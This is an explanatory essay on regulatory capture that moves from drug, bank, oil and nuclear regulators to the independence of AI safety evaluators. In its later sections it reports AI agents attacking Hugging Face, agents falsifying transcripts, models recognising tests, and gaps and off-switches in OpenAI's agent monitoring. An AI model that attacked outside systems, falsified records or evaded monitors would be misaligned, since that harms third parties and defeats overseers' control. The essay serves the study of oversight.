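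The fee does not guarantee approval either. "It buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers. It does not buy yes," the consultant Steven Grossman said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. Preliminary FDA figures for applications filed in the 2024 financial year show that the agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review. The Chamber complains that the FDA turns back too many applications it could ultimately approve, a complaint one would not expect about a wholly captured agency.

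### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also studied whether safety suffered. In March 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to later leave the market for safety reasons or receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. This happened to 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others.

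The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but replied in a 151-page memo that the FDA's own records had also missed some. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 as 15% of the 88 approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

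The conclusion still held, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 10% and 7%, and few people would have paid attention.

Carpenter and a different set of colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more drugs and more measures of harm. They first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Under the fee law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to get approval in its sixth month, just before the deadline, as in its fourth. There was no such rush before 1992. They then compared 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The researchers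 suspect that hurried reviewers skimp on the final steps, such as deciding what the label should warn doctors about.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained several clear errors. They said that after they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the agency was partly defending its own record, which is a reason to check the critique carefully but not to dismiss it.

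Another problem with blaming the fees is that regulators seem to rush approvals even without formal targets. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that those drugs cause more hospitalisations and deaths. If regulators do rush, any deadline might produce the pattern that Carpenter found, including one that Congress imposed on an agency funded entirely by taxes. The fee matters because it gave the industry something to trade for the deadline and made missing the deadline expensive.

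### An Australian regulator with a higher share

Australia's drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, depends on industry even more than the FDA does. A 2022 *BMJ* investigation by Maryanne Demasi found that fees and charges provided 96% of its budget. The agency also has a more direct reason to be quick, because it forfeits a quarter of the evaluation fee if it takes longer than the legal limit, normally 255 working days, to evaluate a new drug.

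Australia's drug regulator gets a larger share of its budget from companies than the FDA does. If that share were what mattered, Australia should approve more bad drugs than the United States, but this is very hard to test. Companies often apply in Australia after they have applied in the United States or Europe, so Australian reviewers can see what other regulators decided and sometimes what has since happened to patients. A good Australian record might come from this information. The Australian regulator may still be less exposed to industry bargaining than the FDA, because the government sets its fees through regulations and the power to charge them does not expire every five years.

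### Banks that could choose their supervisor

American banks have long been able to choose among supervisors by changing the type of licence, or charter, they hold. Before 2011, a mortgage lender could operate as a thrift, a kind of savings bank, under the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office received no money from Congress. Almost all of its funding came from fees on the thrifts it examined, and larger thrifts paid more. A bank that disliked its supervisor could switch to another charter, and the supervisor would lose the bank's fees.

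The Office of Thrift Supervision got 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, the largest thrift it regulated, according to a US Senate subcommittee that investigated the financial crisis. In an email, the office's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Between 2004 and 2008, the office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, many in mortgage lending, but the office relied on the bank's promises to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

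The examiners had found the problems, so ignorance does not explain the leniency. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which would have to repay depositors if the bank failed, pressed in 2008 for a worse safety rating for the same bank, and the thrift office resisted for months. The FDIC is also funded by charges to banks, but an insured bank cannot escape those charges by changing its charter. The FDIC also had its insurance fund to protect, so the disagreement does not isolate the effect of fees. Still, it comes closer than most evidence to the causal test for capture, because the two agencies had much the same facts and the one that could lose the bank as a customer was more lenient.

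The thrift office also attracted new business during the boom. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to it from another federal regulator. Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and other supervisors took over its work the following year.

A larger study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), covers ordinary banks over a longer period. Its sample is examinations between 1996 and 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of them the two take turns leading the examination. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, each bank gets an examination every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition. The rotation makes a good natural experiment because the bank stays the same and the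 law decides which supervisor leads.

The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often when their turn came. The difference alone might mean only that federal examiners were too harsh. But banks whose state examiners had been especially lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the federal examiners had found real problems.

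States charge banks for supervision and can lose them to a national charter, which gives states a financial reason to be lenient. Agarwal and colleagues explained the leniency differently. State supervisors seemed to care more about the local economy, where a harsh rating might cut off lending, and they had fewer staff and less money. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at the banks. If a state's voters wanted their local banks to keep lending, some of the leniency may have been faithful service to those voters.

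More direct evidence comes from banks that switched supervisors by changing charters. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that these banks tended to receive better ratings after the switch than similar banks already under the new supervisor. We would expect this if supervisors were competing for customers.

### Oil revenue and drilling safety

A regulator can have a financial reason to be lenient even if the industry's money never reaches its budget. The Minerals Management Service, the American offshore oil regulator, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and checked that the companies drilled safely. It brought in billions of dollars a year, most of which went to the Treasury.

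Suppose a platform produces 50,000 barrels a day at $80 each and pays the government a royalty of one eighth. Shutting it down for a week to test a safety valve costs the government $3.5 million. The agency's director can show politicians the revenue from every platform that keeps running, but not the accident that an inspection prevented. This can discourage the agency from ordering shutdowns even if no oil company bribes anyone.

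The revenue role fits Christopher Carrigan's view that the agency was following the public's priorities, although the blog post *Regulatory Capture* calls it a textbook example of capture. Congress and successive presidents had made the agency responsible for both production and oversight, but they rewarded only production.

The Obama administration ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service a few weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in April 2010. It moved revenue collection to a new office that October. A year later it divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. All three stayed in the Interior Department, so the same cabinet secretary was still responsible for oil production and safety.

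Congress also expanded the inspection fees on offshore operators to help fund the new safety bureau. The reform made the safety regulator more dependent on industry money but removed its duty to bring in oil revenue. That was a reasonable trade, because an operator has to pay the fee and cannot hire a different inspector. But the new structure was not enough to produce a good regulator. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

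### Nuclear power as a test

If fees alone caused capture, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should be among the most captured agencies in the United States. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Since the early 1990s, the law has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, around 85% in recent years. Reactor owners pay an annual fee of several million dollars, and applicants pay by the hour for reviews.

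Yet the industry and its supporters most often complain that the NRC is too slow and too strict. The terms of its fees help explain this. Owners have to pay them and cannot choose another regulator, and Congress decides the NRC's budget before the agency calculates the fees. Hourly billing also gives the NRC little financial reason to finish quickly.

| Regulator | Share of budget from fees | Can companies switch regulator? | Link between money and speed |
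|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | 77% | No | Deadlines form part of the deal at each renewal |
| Australian drug regulator | 96% | No | Loses a quarter of the fee if late |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Nearly all | Yes | None |
| NRC | About 85% | No | Hourly charges, which rise with longer reviews |

The NRC has also been lenient at times, though its worst known lapse had little to do with its own income. In 2001 its staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The NRC instead let it run until February 2002. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The owner would have owed its annual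 fee either way, so the delay did not help the agency's budget. The staff seem to have absorbed the company's concerns simply by dealing with it.

This is only one agency, and nuclear regulators have unusual reasons for caution because an accident would be so conspicuous. But the case is hard to reconcile with the view that industry money by itself makes a regulator compliant. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could recover. This change may provide a better test because it would bring the NRC closer to the Australian drug regulator, which loses money when it takes too long.

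### Who pays for government checks on AI

The main public bodies that examine AI models in Europe and the United States rely on public money, not fees from AI developers. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission and draws on the EU budget. CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models, belongs to a standards agency in the Commerce Department and depends on funding from Congress.

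Tax funding protects public bodies from the threat of a lost fee, but they can still be short of money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The model use in METR's August investigation was worth $400,000, so the full amount would have covered the model use for 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. A public body that cannot afford its own computing has to ask the companies for help. It also depends on politicians and has little protection from them, as the administration's quick removal of one CAISI director shows.

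Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms pay a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting them because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court did not object to the fee itself. If AI developers were charged the same way, one that was losing billions of dollars while building the most capable models would pay nothing, because the cap depends on profit.

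In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower charge, for assessing certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. American states have also considered fees. Early versions of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would have let a new state division charge developers for its work, but legislators removed the division before the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. New York decided to put its AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which already covers its costs mainly by charging the banks and insurers it supervises.

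Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of them. The government would set the safety results that the private regulators had to achieve and could revoke the licence of any that failed. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would produce better methods than a government agency could invent.

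The Office of Thrift Supervision is a warning about this plan, because AI companies would also choose which regulator to pay. The danger might well be greater in AI because there are only a handful of leading developers. Washington Mutual provided at most 15% of the thrift office's income, but a private regulator with two leading AI developers as clients could lose half its income if one left.

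## How to tell whether a checker has been captured

A checker that depends on the party it checks has a reason to be lenient, but some are strict anyway, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission often has been. Outsiders who want to know whether a checker is lenient or strict usually have little more to go on than a list of its decisions.

If an AI company's safety reviewer has approved every release for three years, the reviewer may be captured. But the releases may all have been safe, or the developers may have fixed the worst faults before each review because they expected a strict reviewer to catch them.

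### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss compare careless claims of capture to a careless murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son argue bitterly a few days before the father's murder, detectives should investigate the son, but the argument alone isn't enough to convict him. Decisions that please an industry are similarly weak evidence of capture, because almost any rule makes some companies richer and others poorer. The economist Roger Noll warned that anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

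Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone else could show the answer to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

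Very few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until it was abolished, probably comes closest. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of intent and action elusive even for the airlines.

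### Trying the standard on METR's investigation

METR and Redwood Research's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test case because the researchers disclosed so much about their dealings with OpenAI.

METR had already published a list of questions that a full investigation of such an incident should answer, and the list is a usable account of what the public interest required. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR said investigators should find out what the agents did, whether they deceived people and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They should also find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. To do this, they would need to run the models involved, interview staff and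 search the training data. People can disagree with this list, and METR itself acknowledged that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one would give the public basic facts sooner.

The evidence of a shift toward OpenAI's interests is mixed. The agreed scope left out the causes in training and the planned fixes, and the researchers could not run the main model. After OpenAI commented on the drafts, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR admits in a footnote about drafting that its need for good relations with companies affected some judgement calls. But OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data, and the final report included unflattering findings. It described about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face and estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

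The causes in training were left out, but the subject still reached the news. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. The finding was unflattering to OpenAI, but the public learned of it from the company itself, and METR had no chance to check it.

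OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, but nobody has shown intent, and OpenAI gave reasons for its choice. It told the researchers that a model first gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store on the start date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the end date. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but the researchers had no mandate to check the start date.

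The case therefore fails Carpenter and Moss's standard. Merger capture requires that the checker's conduct moved toward the company's goals at the public's expense, even if nobody intended it. METR's admission about unspecified wording is not enough to establish that. Someone who could read the successive drafts might be able to tell whether it happened.

### Warning signs

A pattern that falls well short of proof can still justify a closer look. Each of the following has at least one innocent explanation.

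| Warning sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside a limit | Share of results just inside and just outside it, compared with repeat measurements | Developers improve a product until it meets the limit, then stop |
| Reviewers block a falling share of releases | Blocked releases as a share of all those reviewed, split by commercial importance | Products have improved, or developers fix faults before review |
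| Managers override more objections | Overrides as a share of objections, and who approved each one | The checker raises more false alarms |
| Findings become milder between draft and final report | Findings that someone removed, downgraded or reworded | The draft contained mistakes or trade secrets |
| Scope narrows after bad news | Models, dates and topics covered before and after | Another team has taken over the rest |
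| Reviews get shorter | Days and staff hours per release | Better tools, or smaller changes to review |
| Safety posts stay vacant | Days vacant, and the replacement's experience | A reorganisation, or a shortage of candidates |
| Outsiders discover what the checker should have | Share of serious faults that outsiders reported first | The checker had no access, or outsiders had far more chances to find the fault |

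In Gujarat, results clustered just under the limit, which revealed capture only because the back-checks did not show the same cluster. It may be impossible to look for such clusters at AI companies, because nobody can count how many models came in just under a limit that can't be measured. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and that their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

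Several of the other signs have appeared at OpenAI, but any one of them proves little. METR wrote that it had evaluated the company's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple set-ups, and that more effort would probably have revealed higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Less time for testers is worrying, but it might affect every tester a company uses in a busy month and need not reflect a wish for a more favorable result.

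Vacancies can also go unnoticed. Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left his post as OpenAI's head of Preparedness weeks before a LinkedIn post made it public, and that OpenAI had not announced his predecessor's removal either. A count of vacant days based on the company's announcements would have been zero.

The Hugging Face attack is an example of outside discovery. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. But the gap in OpenAI's monitoring is enough to explain the delay, even if there was no leniency.

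Narrowed commitments are hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety policies without logging the changes or giving reasons for them. If a test is missing from the new policy, readers cannot tell whether the company dropped it because it was useless or because the next model was likely to fail it.

Several signs of capture are more convincing than one, unless they have a common cause. A single reorganisation could leave two posts vacant, shorten reviews and reduce the number of blocked releases, in which case an observer has seen only one event. The timing of a change is more helpful than the number of signs. Suppose overrides double in the six months after a safety team moves under the head of research, but stay level at a similar team that did not move. The move is then a much more likely cause than a general increase in false alarms.

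### What a clean record is worth

The simplest warning sign is a reviewer who never objects, and this evidence is stronger when more releases deserved an objection. Suppose 10% of releases deserve an objection and a sound reviewer catches 80% of those. The reviewer then objects to 8% of releases and passes the other 92%. The chance that this reviewer raises no objection in 30 releases is 0.92 to the power 30, or about 8%. In 50 releases it is about 1.5%.

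Now suppose the developers fear the reviewer and fix four out of five serious faults before review. Then only 2% of releases should be stopped, and the same reviewer passes 98.4% of all releases.

| Number of releases | Chance of no objection if 10% deserve to be stopped | Chance of no objection if 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 85% |
| 30 | 8% | 62% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 45% |

A short clean record is therefore weak evidence, and a long one may not be much stronger. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 20% chance that the reviewer is captured and never objects to anything. After 30 clean releases, that estimate should rise to about 75% if one release in ten deserves to be stopped, but only to about 29% if one in 50 does. The outsider usually doesn't know which figure is right. A company that launches ten major models a year would take three years to reach 30, and by then both the models and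 the reviewers might have changed completely.

The calculation also assumes that capture is total, which it rarely is. A reviewer might be strict with small updates and lenient only with the flagship models that bring in most of the revenue, so their overall rate of objections would look nearly normal. An outsider could look at the flagship models alone, but if only six of the 30 releases were flagships, a sound reviewer would still pass all six about 61% of the time.

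### Planted faults

A tester can find out much faster by adding known faults to a release without telling the reviewer, then counting how many the reviewer reports. If a sound reviewer catches 80% of faults, its chance of missing all five of five added faults is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. Missing all five is much stronger evidence than 50 clean releases, because the tester knows the faults were there.

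A reviewer who misses planted faults may be incompetent rather than captured. To tell which, the tester can plant similar faults in releases that matter a great deal to the company and in releases that hardly matter. A reviewer who reports 16 out of 20 faults in minor updates but only 8 out of 20 in flagship models has the skill to find them. Haste could also explain the difference, so the reviewer should have the same amount of time for both.

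The developers shouldn't choose the faults, because they could pick easy ones or warn the reviewer. An outsider or someone working for the board would have to choose them, keep the list secret and make sure every fault is removed before launch. But this tester still needs the company's permission to alter a release. If the company can refuse permission next year, the tester has a reason to plant faults that the reviewer will find.

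METR (2026) reported in March on a related test, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. The attacks revealed several new weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report. The work also produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks, which testers could use to check a monitor again. But developers who have seen those attacks can adjust a monitor to catch them, so repeat tests need new attacks.

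These tests measure what a tool can detect, but a captured checker may detect every fault without acting on any of them. OpenAI's June alert about its agents reached the right people, who let the evaluation continue. A test of the whole checker would have to follow each planted fault from the alarm to the decision, and include some faults that the company could deal with only by delaying something it badly wanted.

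### Back-checks and second teams

A back-check, which repeats some of the original measurements, can expose false or careless reporting. Errors in both directions suggest carelessness, whereas errors that nearly all favour the company suggest deliberate misreporting. Whoever does the back-check must be independent of the first measurer and able to choose what to measure again.

Outside researchers made such a measurement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from the company's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even a perfect monitor would have missed everything in the remaining 6% to 25%. The researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

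Even so, the researchers relied on OpenAI throughout. The Straits Times reported that they used company-issued devices and that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their summary, and they would need the company's permission to return and check them.

A duplicate audit, in which two teams examine the same product without seeing each other's work, also provides an estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with six on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 10, so it seems to catch about 60% of faults. If its 12 faults are about 60% of the total, the product has about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so they probably both missed about four.

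That estimate assumes that the teams' misses are unrelated. If both teams work from the same company-supplied records, they will tend to miss the same faults. Their lists will then match closely, and the product will seem to have fewer faults than it does. The faults that only one team reported are more useful for detecting capture. If the team that hopes for another contract omitted mainly the faults that would have delayed the launch, its omissions are hard to attribute to chance.

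In a duplicate audit, the company should not choose both teams. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discloses that OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Such advisers can catch factual mistakes, but they depend on OpenAI for the work, so their agreement is poor evidence that this dependence didn't affect their conclusions. METR and Redwood's investigation was closer to a duplicate audit, since the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. But OpenAI used their work in its own analysis, and both investigations drew on OpenAI's records.

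### Drafts and published findings

Comparing a checker's draft report with the published version can reveal whether the checker gave way under pressure. Someone with access to both can list every finding that was removed or softened and ask why. Corrections and the removal of trade secrets will explain many of the changes. The changes are more suspicious if the checker dropped a finding without new evidence, or if nearly all of them make the company look better.

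The public usually cannot make this comparison. After the outside review of its monitoring in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, they had been able to tell readers whether OpenAI had cut anything important. Such a statement is a reasonable substitute for seeing the draft if readers trust the evaluator, but a test for capture is meant to establish whether they should.

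A regulator or a court could read both versions in confidence. A committee of the company's parent organisation, like the one that will receive Transluce's full findings, can also read them, but has its own reasons to prefer a mild report.

The comparison also misses anything the checker never wrote down. An evaluator who expects a long argument over a sentence may leave it out of the draft, and the two versions will then match. METR's footnote covers drafting as well as editing, so some of the influence it describes may have come before OpenAI saw any of the text. An investigator would need the evaluator's notes and raw results to find these omissions.

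### What the public can see in 2026

AI companies publish safety policies, which set out what they intend to do, and system cards, which give test results. Some system cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, include the date an outside tester received the model. OpenAI also published a detailed timeline of the Hugging Face attack.

Outside evaluators have provided figures that the companies might not have volunteered, such as the monitoring estimate for OpenAI. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. If METR also recorded who first noticed each incident, it could work out how many the companies' own checkers had missed.

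Figures on safety decisions are much harder to find. The major developers do not seem to regularly publish counts of blocked releases, overrides or hours of review, although a company may have released one of these in passing. *Frontier AI Auditing* observed in January that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, and that outsiders can rarely see the contracts between developers and evaluators. It places the best current AI audits on the lowest of four levels of assurance. Audits at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers them not yet feasible.

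If companies published counts of blocked releases, someone outside the company would have to check those as well, because each company would decide what to count. When a reviewer asks for two more weeks of tests and a launch slips, one company might record a blocked release and another a routine delay.

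## Which remedies work and what they cost

A remedy for capture replaces something the checker would otherwise get from the party it checks. Most remedies replace only one such thing. METR, for example, relies on donations instead of cash from AI companies, but it still needs a company's permission to examine that company's unreleased models.

### Who pays and who chooses

The best-tested remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. This was one of the reforms that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report far more honestly. AI developers could similarly pay set fees into a fund whose managers assign each developer an auditor at random.

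Even if rotating auditors worked perfectly, it would take extra time, because each new auditor has to learn how the developer's systems work. Suppose that takes six weeks and each annual audit takes another ten. Changing auditors every year would mean spending more than a third of the working time on learning. Keeping the same auditor for three years would reduce that to a sixth, but would give the auditor and the developer more time to grow close.

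Politics may be the bigger obstacle. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex bonds, so that issuers could no longer pick the agency. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never created the board. An assignment scheme can also fail after it starts. If the developers elect the fund's managers, auditors will need to please the developers as a group.

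For a permanent regulator, a compulsory fee set by law is simpler. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee has no expiry date, and reactor owners can't choose another regulator. Companies pay the fee and usually pass some of the cost on to customers. A fee like this stops protecting the regulator's independence once the industry can negotiate its renewal, as drug companies do.

### Seeing and publishing without permission

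A law can give auditors direct access to a company's records, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. The company then has to guard against leaks by the auditor, and the auditor still sees only what the company recorded. An independent measuring tool avoids this limit by collecting its own data.

American regulators tested cars in laboratories on a fixed driving schedule. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the schedule and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on the road with portable instruments and found that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015.

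AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, and evaluators could likewise study models in ordinary use. But while the researchers could get a Volkswagen without asking the company, nobody can do that with a model that a company uses only internally. Independent tools therefore can't replace legal access to the systems that evaluators most want to see.

A checker also needs to be able to publish what it finds. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in many companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. According to Google, makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Other things also changed in those years, so the deadline may not explain the drop, but it does spare the researchers from negotiating over each flaw. When a maker misses the deadline, its users are at greater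 risk because attackers can read about a flaw they can still exploit.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for a similar limit on AI companies. Evaluators would keep full editorial control. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The two sides could still disagree about which redactions qualify, since a company can describe a great deal as intellectual property.

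### The power to stop, and protection for those who use it

When the checker and the company disagree about a launch, stop authority means the company has to persuade the checker before going ahead, whereas otherwise the launch proceeds unless the checker persuades somebody to halt it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose embedding outside auditors in AI companies with the power to stop research and releases. The auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible, who could not use AI while answering. If nobody on the team understood an important part of the work, it would have to stop, along with any release that depended on it, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release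 anything. The company could appeal.

The proposal is attractive when AI writes most of the code, because an engineer who approves work without understanding it isn't checking it. But it is untested, and the auditors would be under great pressure to accept weak answers. Failing a team in an oral examination could delay a model worth billions of dollars, which would be especially hard for auditors who depend on the company for next year's contract.

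A reporting line outside the product organisation, such as NASA's independent technical authority, gives a checker some protection from this pressure. But a separate office may hear about a design change only after engineers have made it. A chief executive can also still overrule the checker, as NASA's administrator did in 2006.

Protection from dismissal matters most for employees who take a warning outside their chain of command. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either the auditors or the SEC did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties substantially changed.

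Legal protection for whistleblowers has often been weak in practice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned American public companies from punishing employees who report fraud. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won their complaints at the first stage during the Act's first three years. Some complaints presumably deserved to fail, but a safety researcher who knew that figure would have good reason to keep quiet.

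Paying whistleblowers may work better than protecting them. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But rewards also attract weak claims, and someone has to investigate them all. A reward based on recovered money would do little for AI safety, because there is no money to recover if a dangerous model has not yet hurt anyone.

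### Shares, job offers and licences

Banning auditors from owning equity in the developers they audit removes a simple conflict of interest. If an auditor owns $2 million of a developer's shares and an unfavorable report would lower the price by 5%, publishing it would cost the auditor $100,000. The ban is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. However, it excludes former employees who won't sell their shares, and it does nothing about auditors who hope to work for the company later.

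Cooling-off periods address an auditor's hope of being hired by the company they audit. Under a one-year rule, an auditor who finishes an audit in April can't join the company until the following April. The auditor has less to gain from a lenient report because the job offer may be gone by then. But the rule makes auditing less attractive to talented people, and it does not stop an auditor from pleasing several possible employers at once, as the patent examiners did.

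California recently dropped most of this protection from its AI auditing bill, AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version, as given on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. The law also stops recent employees from auditing their former employer for 12 months, but only if they had a substantial part in the work under audit.

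Open-source licences can preserve a tool after a company buys its maker. When Oracle bought Sun Microsystems in 2010, it acquired OpenOffice, a free set of office programs. Many developers left that year and continued the work as LibreOffice, which people still use. The licence let them copy the code, but the project survived because they were willing to keep working on it. Keeping a testing tool such as Promptfoo up to date would be harder than maintaining a word processor.

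### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress adopted several of these remedies together in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom later failed, both over false accounts. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other services.

The Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for choosing and paying a public company's auditor. It banned auditors from selling services such as bookkeeping and financial system design to the companies they audited, and it required audit firms to replace the lead partner on each company's audit after five years. A firm could not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer had worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year.

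Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body overseen by the SEC, to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Previously, the firms had mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB gets most of its income from a compulsory fee on public companies, so the firms it inspects do not control its budget.

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that it was hard to say how much the Act had contributed. Changes to stock exchange rules at about the same time, and executives' reaction to Enron's recent collapse, could also have improved reporting.

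The evidence for inspections is better, because some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Act, and that these firms had generally done poorer work than those that continued.

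The other parts have weaker support. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between several of the banned services and later corrections to a company's accounts. Roberta Romano, a law professor, cited evidence of this kind when she called parts of the Act "quack corporate governance". But an auditor who goes easy on a consulting client may also prevent corrections to its accounts, so a study of corrections could miss the worst cases.

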